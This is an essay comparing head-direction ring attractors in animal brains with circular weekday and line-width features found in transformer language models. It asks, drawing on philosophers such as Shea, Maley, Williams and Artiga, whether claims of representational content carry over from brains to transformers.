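# Head-direction rings in brains and circular features in transformers: does the case for content carry over?

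## The two cases and how they differ

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire most when an animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is. The neuroscientist James Ranck discovered them in rats, and he and colleagues including Jeffrey Taube published the first full descriptions in 1990. Researchers have since found such cells in species from insects to primates. At any moment, a few cells with similar preferred directions fire strongly while the rest stay quiet, and the peak passes from one cell to the next as the animal turns. The cells form a ring when arranged by preferred direction, with a bump of activity at the current heading. Neuroscientists routinely say that this ring represents which way the head points.

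Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained AI models, have found rings too. In some language models, the states for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Researchers often use the neuroscientists' term and say that the circle "represents" the day of the week. The two rings look alike when plotted but work very differently, so it is unclear whether the reasons for saying that the brain's ring represents head direction also support the claim about the circle in language models.

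### The brain's ring

The leading explanation of head-direction cells is a kind of network called a ring attractor. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A marble in a bowl has one such state, at the bottom, while a marble in a circular gutter has a loop of them. If the marble is nudged up the side of the gutter, it rolls back down, but if it is pushed along the gutter, it stays where it stops. In a ring attractor, the activity of a network of neurons likewise settles onto a loop of stable states.

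Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a version of the standard model that fits on one line:

$$\tau\,\frac{dh_j}{dt} = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\Big[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\Big]\phi(h_k) + c$$

Here $N$ is the number of cells, $h_j$ is the total input to cell $j$, and $\theta_j$ is its preferred direction. The function $\phi$ turns input into a firing rate, which equals the input when it is positive and is zero otherwise. The term $-h_j$ is a leak, which on its own would make a cell's activity fade with the time constant $\tau$. In this model $\tau$ is a tenth of a second, so less than one per cent of the activity would remain after half a second. The network has to counteract this leak to remember a heading.

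It does so through the connections, which are the terms in square brackets. The cosine term is positive between cells whose directions differ by less than 90° and negative beyond that, so neighbours excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other. $J_I$ is negative and adds equal inhibition between all pairs, which keeps activity from spreading round the whole ring. The constant $c$ drives every cell equally, so it favours no direction. The sine term carries the turning signal $v$, which is zero while the head is still.

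For example, a ring of eight cells 45° apart, with $J_E = 4$, $J_I = -3.31$ and $c = 1$, can hold a bump in which the cell for 0° fires at rate 1, its two neighbours fire at 0.71, and the other five are silent. The cell at 0° acts on itself with weight 4 − 3.31 = 0.69 (each "cell" in the model can stand for a group of neurons that share a direction), and each neighbour acts on it with weight 2.83 − 3.31 = −0.48. These contributions cancel almost exactly, so the steady drive keeps the cell at 1. For the cell at 45° the connections contribute −0.29, which leaves it at 0.71. For the cell at 90° they contribute −1, which cancels the drive, and cells further round receive more inhibition still. Every active cell's input therefore equals its current rate, and the bump stays where it is.

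The weight between adjacent cells in this example is slightly negative because the uniform inhibition is stronger than the excitation from the cosine term. Adjacent cells still inhibit each other far less than distant ones do.

The arithmetic is the same whichever cell is at the top, so the bump could sit at any of the eight directions. With this value of $J_E$ it can also rest between them. Halfway from 0° to 45°, four cells fire, at 0.35, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.35. This takes careful tuning, because Noorman and colleagues showed that a network of $N$ cells has only $N-3$ such values of $J_E$, and that with any other value the bump slides towards one of a few fixed angles. For networks with very many cells, *Mapping low-dimensional dynamics to high-dimensional neural activity* (Barak and Romani, 2020) gives a simple formula for the resting bump in the classic ring model. A cell with preferred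 direction $\theta$ fires in proportion to $\cos(\theta-\psi) - \cos\theta_C$, or not at all where this is negative. The angle $\psi$ is the bump's position, and $\theta_C$, which is 90° in the eight-cell example, is half its width.

When the head turns, with $v = 0.31$, the sine term adds input on one side of the bump and removes it on the other. The cell at 45° gains about 0.055 and the cell at −45° loses the same amount. Dividing by $\tau$ gives the initial rates of change, so the first cell's activity begins to rise, and the second's to fall, by 0.55 a second. After half a second the peak is roughly midway between 0° and 45°. After a second it has reached 45°, and the cell there fires at about 1 while the cells at 0° and 90° fire at about 0.71. If the turning signal then stops, the bump stays at 45°.

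The bump in this network moves at $v/4\tau$ radians a second, so a signal half as strong that lasts twice as long takes it to the same place, and an opposite signal brings it back. The bump's position is a running total of the turns. Keeping track of heading or position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration.

In the brain, the sine term has to correspond to actual cells. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes the usual proposal, which adds two groups of rotation cells. Both groups receive input from the head-direction cells and send it back slightly displaced, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. While the head is still, their inputs to the head-direction cells balance. A turn excites one group more than the other, which moves the bump.

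Adding up movements also accumulates errors. Noise that distorts the bump's shape dies away because the network returns to its loop of resting states. The network does not correct noise that shifts the bump along the loop, and according to Khona and Fiete, the variance of the resulting drift grows in proportion to elapsed time. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in terms of cost, reporting that rotating the bump, which updating a heading requires, is the lowest-cost operation a ring attractor can perform. The ease of rotation that makes the ring useful for tracking heading therefore also lets it drift.

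Animals correct the drift using visual landmarks. In the model Langdon and colleagues describe, landmark cells send visual information directly to the head-direction cells for the matching direction, which moves the bump back to the correct position. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes this correction in insects and rodents, where self-motion signals update the compass and external landmarks anchor it.

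Across species, most head-direction networks represent a single heading at any time, keep it when the animal stops moving, update it by integrating angular velocity, and use directional cues to correct drift. For example, *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* (Petrucco, Lavian et al., 2023) reports that in larval zebrafish, a bump of activity rotates when the fish makes a directional swim and otherwise stays stable for many seconds. A ring attractor accounts for all four properties, and recordings from flies and rodents broadly fit the model, although the wiring behind the rodent ring is still uncertain.

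Grid cells, in a region of the mammalian brain called the entorhinal cortex, extend the idea to two dimensions. Each grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which form a regular triangular lattice. Cells with the same spacing make up a module, and within a module the pattern of activity repeats whenever the animal has moved one full period in either of two directions. A surface that closes on itself in two directions is a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, and recordings from thousands of grid cells in rats have shown activity with this shape. Langdon and colleagues point out that the torus, unlike the head-direction ring, does not share the shape of what the cells track, and that neuroscientists still debate its purpose. So the shape of the activity alone does not settle what the activity is about, even in the brain.

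### The transformer's circle

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each vector separately.

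Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so the vector for a token at the end of the stack is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta_l$ is everything layer $l$ adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can use anything earlier layers have added, which stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and makes another pass. Every layer has its own weights and adds to a given token's vector once, so the transformer has no counterpart to the ring's equation, in which the same connections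 act on the same cells repeatedly until the pattern settles.

The weekday circle is in the residual stream. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result in a plane. In one group, from layer 7 of GPT-2, the activations on weekday tokens lay around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. The months formed another circle. The researchers found similar circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model, and also tested whether models use them to calculate.

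The weekday and month loops in Mistral's activations are only roughly circular. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots them in three dimensions instead of two, and they weave up and down through the third. The comparison with the brain depends on the loops being closed and in the right order, and they are.

That comparison is easiest to see if we treat firing rates the way interpretability researchers treat activations. If the rates of the eight model cells are eight coordinates, each position of the bump is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and moving the bump once round the ring traces a closed loop. Neuroscientists call such a smooth curve or surface, on or near which the observed states lie, a manifold. Recording a mouse's head-direction cells and plotting weekday activations both produce a loop in a high-dimensional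 space, with a sensible labelling of the points along it. But the mouse's ring contains all the states of a circuit devoted to heading, whereas the weekday loop is one component of a vector that also carries a lot of other information.

### Vehicle, content and structural correspondence

The claim that either loop represents something involves two things that philosophers distinguish, a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the ink marks "roses are red" on a sheet of paper are a vehicle, which one can measure, smudge or photocopy.

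A vehicle's content is what it is about. The ink marks are about flowers and their colour. Egan ties content to accuracy in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, where a state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and is accurate if they are that way. A kitchen clock showing ten past four is accurate if it is ten past four and mistaken otherwise. A claim about content is stronger than a claim about correlation because it implies that the state can be mistaken.

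In the brain, the vehicle is a pattern of firing with its bump at, say, 90°. If neuroscientists are right, its content is that the head points 90° from some reference direction, and the pattern is mistaken if the head points elsewhere. In the transformer, the vehicle is an activation vector somewhere on the loop. Its content might be the day Monday or something about the word "Monday", and it is much less obvious what would make the vector mistaken.

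A structural correspondence is a way of matching two sets of things so that relations within one mirror relations within the other. On a railway line map, the dots are in the same order as the stations, though the map doesn't show the distances between them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in the brain, which fire when a rat is at a particular spot and tend to be active together when their spots are close together. Both loops have such a correspondence, since adjacent positions of the bump match adjacent headings, and adjacent places on the weekday loop match successive days.

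Williams stresses that such correspondences are easy to find. With enough freedom in the matching, almost any structure mirrors almost any other, so theorists rarely treat a correspondence as enough for content. They also require, for example, that the system use the correspondence. The case for content in the brain's ring rests on much more than its shape.

### What the brain has and a forward pass lacks

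Engels and colleagues found the weekday loops in text-bound models, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Many newer models also take in images or act through software tools, and would need separate treatment. The table compares one forward pass of a text-bound model with a head-direction ring.

| Property | Head-direction ring | One forward pass of a text-bound transformer |
|---|---|---|
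| Self-maintaining dynamics | Feedback between cells holds the bump in place and removes distortions | Lacks the feedback; in part, the running sum carries a value on to later layers |
| Path integration | A velocity signal moves the bump, whose position adds up past turns | Has no movements of its own to add up; in part, it can work out an offset such as "two days after Monday" |
| Sensory coupling | The inner ear reports turns, and landmarks correct the bump | Has no senses; in part, the input tokens set the state, and people who live in the world wrote the text |
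| Evolved function | Natural selection shaped the circuit in animals that had to find their way | Has no evolutionary history; in part, training shaped the weights for predicting text |

The argument gets difficult at the entries marked "in part", such as the one in the first row. A value in the residual stream persists because nothing has altered it. If it is disturbed, nothing in the architecture itself restores it, whereas a distorted bump in the brain's ring recovers. But a trained network may contain layers that happen to correct errors, and Khona and Fiete allow that a few feedforward steps can reduce error and retrieve stored patterns without any attractor. On their account, recurrence is needed for activity that sustains itself and for integration over time. So a forward pass may well have some of the robustness of the brain's ring without the memory.

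A transformer given a written list of left and right turns may report the final heading correctly, but it can attend to every earlier token when it answers. In a head-direction ring, each turn moves the bump of activity, and the bump is the only record of past turns.

The two cases differ widely on the third row, but not completely. When the activity bump in a rat's head-direction ring has drifted, seeing a familiar landmark can correct it. A transformer's weekday activation responds to the word "Monday" in the prompt, and if the prompt is wrong, the model can't look at a calendar to correct it. Still, the model learned the order of the days from text written by people who were keeping track of actual days.

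The fourth row depends on what counts as a function. Some philosophers tie a state's content to its function, which in animals is usually explained by natural selection. Shea also counts learning with feedback as a source of functions, so states in a trained network might have them too. But the feedback that shaped these models rewarded correct predictions of the next token, and it takes further argument to show that any state in them has the function of tracking the day.

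While the brain was the only case, nobody had to choose between the four properties in the table. Head-direction cells have all of them, so anyone who asked why the ring represents heading could point to whichever seemed most natural. Shea observes that there is no agreed answer to what determines a representation's content, and that the cognitive sciences have done very well without one. The weekday loop in transformers has the circular shape and, at best, a partial version of each of the other three properties. We therefore need to ask which property justified saying that the ring represents heading, and whether its absence from a transformer matters.

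## First view: content comes from a structure the system uses

Headings form a circle, and so do the positions of the activity bump. An animal can find its way by relying on the match between the two circles. Some philosophers hold that a structural correspondence like this gives a state its content when the system exploits it, which means using it in a way that explains why the system succeeds at some task. This condition does not require neurons, feedback or natural selection, so a circle inside a transformer could in principle meet it.

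Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, puts the idea of a structural correspondence into a formula. Take a set of vehicles $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a relation $V$ among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation $H$ among them. The two correspond if some function $f$ assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles,

$$V(v_i, v_j)\ \leftrightarrow\ H\big(f(v_i), f(v_j)\big)$$

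In the eight-cell ring, for example, $V$ relates bump positions one step apart, and $H$ relates headings 45° apart.

### Why a correspondence alone is too cheap

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, calls the existence of such a mapping an "extremely undemanding condition", because anyone can make one up. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, imagines a thermometer whose liquid stands at 12 cm at 0 °C, 44 cm at 1 °C and 5 cm at 2 °C. The heights look random, but if we define a new order in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm, the order of the heights mirrors the order of the temperatures. We can do the same with a language model by listing its activation vectors for any seven words and defining "next" as next in the list, with the first following the last. The seven vectors then correspond to the days of the week.

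Maley's remedy is to count only relations of magnitude that the things already have, such as one height exceeding another. Headings have no smallest or largest, but the angular distance between them is a magnitude, and distance around the ring preserves it. The weekday loop also qualifies, at least roughly, because the activations for successive days lie next to each other. Maley concludes that structural representation is the same thing as analog representation, which is found in liquid thermometers and clocks with hands, and that maps and photographs differ only in having more dimensions.

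Preserving a magnitude does not make something a representation. Maley has a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office. Its temperature probably rises and falls with the air temperature, but the statue does not represent the temperature of anything.

A correspondence also leaves open what a state is about. A circle looks the same when rotated or flipped, so there are fourteen ways (seven rotations, each with its mirror image) to pair the seven places on the weekday loop with the seven days while keeping neighbouring days together. The loop matches the seven notes of a musical scale equally well. Williams imagines a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to have distances among them that mirror the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, a match that would explain nothing the frog does.

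### What use adds

Williams uses a summary by the philosophers Lee and Calder of when a correspondence helps to explain behaviour. They say it does so when a system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles the things that matter to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

The standard example is the rat's place cells. Cells for nearby places are strongly connected but do not sit side by side in the brain, so the map lies in the connections. Recordings show that before a rat runs along a path, the cells for the places on it can fire in the order the rat will pass through those places. One hypothesis, which Artiga takes from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is that such sequences help rats choose the shortest route.

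Suppose a rat can reach food by two routes, one through the places where four place cells fire and the other through the places where nine do. If the places are evenly spread, the route with four cells is shorter. Now suppose a surgeon strengthened the connections between cells for places on opposite sides of a wall. Each cell would still fire in its own place, but if rats choose routes by comparing sequences of place cells, the rat would plan routes through the wall. Its success would therefore depend on the relations among the cells as well as on what each cell responds to. Researchers have recorded such sequences but have not yet established that rats compare them to choose routes.

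Shea himself points out that a complete causal account of how a rat's inputs lead to its movements need not mention what any brain state is about. Describing the contents of those states relates them to the rat's surroundings, and so explains how its internal organisation solves a problem in the world, such as reaching food by the shortest route.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, and Shea in his later book, suggest testing whether a system uses a correspondence by strengthening the match between the two sets of relations to see if the system does better, then weakening it to see if it does worse. Artiga applies this test to a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires fifty times faster when a bat is near. If a drug made it fire a hundred times faster instead, the cricket would escape as often as before, so the ratio between the two rates plays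 no part in its success.

A map can fail the test too. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but this layout may exist only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells while keeping their connections would not harm the animal's sight.

The head-direction ring passes this test because path integration, which adds up turns, works only if neighbouring positions on the ring stand for neighbouring headings. Suppose the ring were rewired so that a 45° turn moved the bump from the position for 0° to the position for 180°, while landmarks still set the right position for every heading. In a familiar, well-lit room the animal would often manage, because landmarks would keep correcting the bump. In the dark its sense of direction would go wrong at the first turn.

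On this view, the ring's dynamics matter because they keep the structure usable. The attractor preserves the relations among positions that the rest of the brain needs, and path integration keeps the bump up to date when landmarks are missing. A street map needs no such mechanism because paper keeps its shape. A transformer may not need one either, since the residual stream carries its vectors from layer to layer and the earlier tokens remain available.

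A transformer's lack of attractors and path integration therefore does not by itself count against the claim that its circles have content. But path integration is the clearest case of the brain using the ring's structure, so anyone who claims that a transformer's circle has content has to find another way the transformer uses the circle's structure.

### Williams's two questions for language models

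For any structure inside a language model, Williams asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relations among its states, and whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match something outside the model.

Requiring causal sensitivity rules out structure the system doesn't use. For example, neurons differ in colour, and those differences might mirror some set of relations in the world, but no process in the brain responds to them. Experiments on language models can easily fail to test whether the model uses the relations between its vectors. If researchers replace the vector for Monday with the vector for Tuesday and the model's answer changes, they have shown that the vector matters, but not that its relations to the other vectors do, because a model that stored the days as seven unrelated vectors would respond in the same way.

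Williams finds better evidence in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who asked models for capital cities. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to a state that would have produced "Poland", turning it into one that produced "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". If adding one vector gives the right capital for many countries, the processing probably depends on how the states are arranged. In 37 per cent of cases, however, adding the vector made no difference. Williams also speculates that a model might work out the vector from an example in the prompt, such as France and Paris, and then apply it to Poland, but the experiment did not show this.

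The question of success relevance is meant to exclude cases like the frog and the asteroids. Williams discusses an experiment in which Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity off another model's activations, to recover the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed the activations away from the position the probe identified as correct, the language models became much worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing the activations the other way helped only slightly.

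Williams has two reservations about this experiment. The models had learned only to predict text, so their success should depend on how probable their answers are, not on whether they are true. The researchers also tested only the match with geography, but the models might have relied on patterns in how place names occur together in text. Williams proposes an experiment that would test the match with geography against the match with these patterns.

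### Attention and the comparison of states

None of these experiments shows a model comparing two states directly, which would be the plainest way to use a relation between them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention lets transformers do this. An attention head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each token it can look at. It takes the inner product of the query with each key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For vectors of a given length, the inner product is largest when they point the same way. It determines how much information the head takes from each token, so what the head does depends on a relation between two states.

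Mallory contrasts this with recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model that reads a text one token at a time and compresses what it has read so far into a single vector, the hidden state. These networks have no operation that computes how two word vectors are related. On Mallory's account, a relation among states represents something only if some operation uses it, so attention makes available contents that a recurrent network leaves implicit.

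Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict text with lines of fixed width, a model has to work out when the next word will no longer fit. The number of characters so far in the line lies along a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, and the line width lies along another curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

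A simplified version shows why curves help. Place a count of $i$ characters at an angle of $2i$ degrees on a circle and a width of $k$ characters at $2k$ degrees. If the head rotates the count by 10° and takes the inner product with the width, the result is

$$\cos\big(2(k - i - 5)^\circ\big)$$

which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along a straight line, the inner product would just be $k \times i$. That is 1,400 for 35 characters in a line of 40, where the end is near, and 2,000 for 20 characters in a line of 100, where it is far away. The model has several such heads with different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

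Interventions confirmed that the model relies on these states. When the researchers deleted the part of the activations that carries the count, predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the state with the average state for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the attention heads involved and throw off the model's estimate of its position, so the state can be wrong, as a state with content should be able to be. A stricter test would reshape the curve while keeping every count distinguishable, but the heads' weights already show that the comparison depends on the geometry.

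Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's counting features to place cells because each feature responds to a particular range of positions. For this content, which is about the text itself, both of Williams's questions have good answers in a transformer without any attractor.

Mallory's argument nevertheless runs into a difficulty with the ring attractor, which is a recurrent network with a single state. If recurrence prevented a system from exploiting relations, the brain's ring would fail a condition that the transformer meets. But the equation for the ring contains a comparison of its own. With the bump at angle $\psi$, the cosine connections give cell $j$ the input

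$$\frac{J_E}{N}\sum_k \cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)\,\phi(h_k) = A\cos(\theta_j-\psi)$$

where $A$ depends on the size of the bump. In the eight-cell example, $A$ is 1, so with the bump at 0° the cell at 45° receives 0.71, the cell at 90° receives nothing and the cell at 180° receives −1. Each cell's input depends on its angular distance from the bump. Mathematically, the sum is an inner product between an arrow in the cell's preferred direction and the combined arrow of all the active cells, which is the same operation that Mallory credits to attention.

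In attention, both vectors come from the text in front of the model, so a head can compare any two tokens it has access to. In the ring, the connections fix one vector, so the network can compare its present activity only with that fixed layout. It cannot compare the current heading with the heading a minute ago, because it holds one bump at a time. Mallory is right that attention can compare two states that a system holds at once, and this favours the transformer. But this does not show that recurrent networks cannot exploit structure, because the ring does so whenever a turn moves the bump.

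### Whether "use" is too loose

Artiga doubts that the requirement of use is strict enough. The cricket's ear cell fails the test of strengthening and weakening, but the cricket does use a correspondence in a weaker sense. It escapes because the cell is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is none, and two states are enough to make a structure. If this weaker kind of use counts, simple detectors such as thermostats also qualify, and the requirement excludes very little.

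Artiga considers several ways to make it stricter. One is to require that relations among the states contribute to success. When a bee learns that yellow flowers hold nectar, for example, the link in its brain has to match a lasting connection between colour and food. Another is to require, as Shea does in a later book, that some component respond to the relation. Artiga's example is the hypothesis that, in vision, neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in step when both properties belong to one object, and other neurons detect the synchrony.

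Another version requires the system to perform several mathematical operations on its states. Insects may meet this requirement when they find food by comparing the present view with a stored one and moving to reduce the difference. The strictest version also requires offline use, in which the system runs through its states while the surroundings are not driving them, as when a rat plans a route.

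The examples look more like representations with each addition, but Artiga suspects that the additions explain this, not the correspondence, since a mere detector relies on a correspondence too. The additions also don't reliably occur together. A body clock can work offline, keeping time for days without any outside signal, but it may be only a detector of the time of day.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants structural representations to form one natural category, but a smaller one for the claim about heading. Artiga accepts that correspondences help to explain success, and leaves aside what fixes a state's content. The claim about heading needs only a sense of "use" that excludes coincidences and bare detectors, and requiring a component that responds to the relations is enough to exclude them. The ring's connections are such a component, since their effect depends on angular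 distance, and so are the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare count with width. Anyone who still finds "use" too vague to support content in a transformer would have to reject content in the brain's ring for the same reason.

Maley would leave use out of the definition. A photograph has its structure whether or not anyone looks at it, so Maley separates representations from the computations that act on them. Mallory disagrees and calls a structure merely analog if no operation exploits it. Such a structure can still be useful, because a small error in its state produces only a small error in what it represents, but it becomes a structural representation only when some operation acts on its relations.

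The disagreement changes little about the evidence needed to show that the weekday loop represents something. Maley's account covers only what type of representation something is, given that it is one. Maley adds that, for large language models, researchers need independent reasons to claim that a state represents anything, including evidence about what changes the state and what effects it has downstream.

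Krakauer and Ramsey set a higher standard for the brain too. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that explanations that treat a neural state as just a link in a causal chain can do as well as explanations that call it a representation. The evidence for representation should therefore depend, for example, on how higher-level operations use the state. By that standard, later layers of a transformer would have to use the arrangement of the days, for instance by moving the same number of steps around the loop from any starting day. Showing that changing a weekday vector changes the model's answer would not be enough.

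## Second view: content depends on the dynamics that hold and update the state

On the first view, the ring attractor's feedback and its summing of head turns matter because they keep a useful structure working. On the second view, a ring-shaped cloud of activity represents heading only if some mechanism holds a value on the ring and moves it when the head turns. Three arguments support this view. They are easy to confuse because the brain's ring meets the conditions of all three, but they lead to different conclusions about transformers.

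### A variable of the network or of the analysis

A few dozen visual cells might each fire when a different object in a room is straight ahead. As the animal turns, the cells fire in order, and their combined activity traces a closed loop from which a researcher could read the animal's heading. But the loop comes from the arrangement of the furniture. It would disappear if somebody cleared the room, because the connections between the cells don't tie them into a ring.

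We cannot distinguish this arrangement from a ring attractor by plotting activity. Langdon and colleagues argue that without a link to the underlying circuit, a manifold is "merely an abstract statistical description" of what a population of neurons does. One problem is that high-dimensional activity can be reduced to a few dimensions in infinitely many ways. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which activity varies most, whether or not that variation is related to the task. Other methods fit a separate direction for each task variable, which hides any interaction between the variables.

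The choice of method can change the conclusion. For example, researchers trained recurrent networks on a task in which context determines which stimulus matters. A regression-based method and a method that fits a small circuit to the activity gave contradictory accounts of how the networks represented the irrelevant stimulus. When researchers perturbed the networks, the results supported only the account from the fitted circuit.

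Langdon and colleagues' example of a good explanation is that of the fruit fly's head-direction system, whose cells sit in a physical circle in the brain. Researchers have mapped the connections there cell by cell and found the local excitation that sustains the bump of activity, as well as the rotation cells that theorists had predicted some twenty years earlier. When researchers artificially induce a second bump, the first disappears. None of these observations requires choosing a projection.

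This argument is about explanation, and it takes a further step to reach a conclusion about content. Langdon and colleagues freely call manifolds "representations", including in mammals whose wiring is unknown. They also point out that a manifold doesn't determine its circuit, since a ring could arise from excitation between head-direction cells or from structured inhibition between those cells and the rotation cells. If we had to know the wiring before making a claim about content, we couldn't yet make one about the rat's ring. It is more reasonable to require evidence that the network's own workings depend on the variable. Feedback between cells is one way to meet that requirement, but there are others.

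### Holding a value when the input stops

The philosopher William Ramsey has argued that much of what neuroscientists call representation is only detection. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses one of Ramsey's examples, the infrared sensor in an automatic tap. The sensor turns the water on when hands appear, just as a handle does when somebody turns it, and we learn nothing more about the tap by saying that the sensor represents hands.

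But behaviour can depend on something that isn't currently acting on the system. Someone in Rome can count the windows of their flat in New York, an example Morgan takes from the philosopher Andy Clark. The flat has no effect on them at that moment, so something inside them has to stand in for it. A state that persists without input could do this, while a state that follows its cause and stops with it seems to be just a step in a causal chain.

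The bump on the head-direction ring persists in the dark, when the animal still has a heading but can't see any landmarks. A memory task for monkeys is a purer case because the stimulus itself is gone. The monkey sees a spot at some angle around a circle on a screen, and after the spot disappears and a delay passes, it has to report where the spot was. During the delay, activity in the prefrontal cortex contains a ring of states, one for each remembered angle.

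Langdon and colleagues add that only 5 to 10 per cent of the cells there fire steadily through the delay. The firing of the rest rises and falls in complicated ways, but the activity of the population as a whole varies along directions that leave its position on the ring unchanged, so the population can hold a value without any single cell firing steadily.

### Moves between states that mirror moves in the world

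The remaining argument is the most interesting for transformers because it makes the dynamics part of the correspondence. Its best-known example is the neural integrator, a brainstem circuit that helps control the eyes. When you look to one side, the tissue around each eye pulls it back towards the centre, so the muscles need a steady signal that depends on the eye's position. But the commands that move the eyes encode velocities, and the integrator converts them into a position signal.

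The position of the eye at time $t$ is its starting position plus everything it has moved since:

$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t \dot{E}(s)\,ds$$

An eye that turns at 20° a second for half a second ends up 10° from where it began. To see how a circuit can do the same sum, take a single unit with activity $r$, feedback of strength $w$ onto itself and a velocity signal $I$:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + w\,r + I$$

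If $w$ is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the leak and only the input changes $r$. Let an activity of 1 stand for 10° to the right, and let $\tau$ be a tenth of a second, as in the model of the ring. If a velocity of 20° per second produces an input of 0.2, then $r$ rises from 0 at 2 per second and reaches 1 after half a second. When the input stops, $r$ stays at 1 and the eye stays at 10°. The unit can hold any other value too, so its stable states form a line, whereas those of the ring attractor form a loop.

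A small change in $w$ upsets this balance. With $w = 0.9$, the activity would fall from 1 to 0.37 within a second, and the eye would drift back to less than 4°. The real circuit distributes the task across many cells, but *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* makes the same point about networks, which need precisely tuned positive feedback and some way to adjust their connections to keep it tuned.

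Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, uses work on this system to argue that computational neuroscience posits structural representations, which Ramsey had thought typical only of older theories of cognition. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that the circuit and the eye share a mathematical relation. The circuit integrates its inputs to produce its output, and the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. This explains why the circuit integrates rather than, say, multiplies or factorises, since no other operation would move the eyes to the right place. The shared relation also helped theorists infer that the circuit integrates, because they knew that velocity signals went in and position signals came out, and they knew how velocity and position are related in a moving eye.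 Neuroscientists' diagrams use the same letter, $E$, for the neural activity and the position of the eye.

The correspondence in the previous section was between positions: neighbouring states stand for neighbouring headings. This one is between moves. Write $f(s)$ for the eye position that state $s$ stands for, and $U_v(s)$ for the state that the circuit reaches from $s$ after receiving a signal for velocity $v$ over a time $\Delta t$. The moves match if

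$$f\big(U_v(s)\big) = f(s) + v\,\Delta t$$

for every state and every velocity within the eye's range. For the head-direction ring the sum goes round the circle, so that a 20° turn from 350° leads to 10°.

A set of states can pass the test for positions but fail the test for moves. In a faulty integrator, for example, the states may lie in the right order along the line, but the signal for a 10° movement may shift the state by 10° near the centre and by only 5° further out. After one movement from the centre, the state is correct. After a second, the eye should be at 20°, but the state stands for 15°. The error is in how the circuit updates the state, not in the map from states to positions.

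It is unclear how much of the circuit's dynamics this argument requires. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, show that many line-attractor models fit the circuit, so the correspondence between changes in its state and changes in eye position doesn't depend on one particular pattern of feedback. Shagrir (2014), in *The brain as a model of the world*, suggests, without arguing for it there, that computing in these sciences means being a dynamical process that models another domain. In a later version, Shagrir (2017), in *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World*, instead holds that the function from inputs to outputs mirrors the world. A network that received all the velocities at once and added them up in a single pass would compute that function too, without an attractor. Excluding it means insisting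 that the intermediate states match the intermediate positions, and it isn't obvious why content should depend on that.

### Where this leaves a transformer

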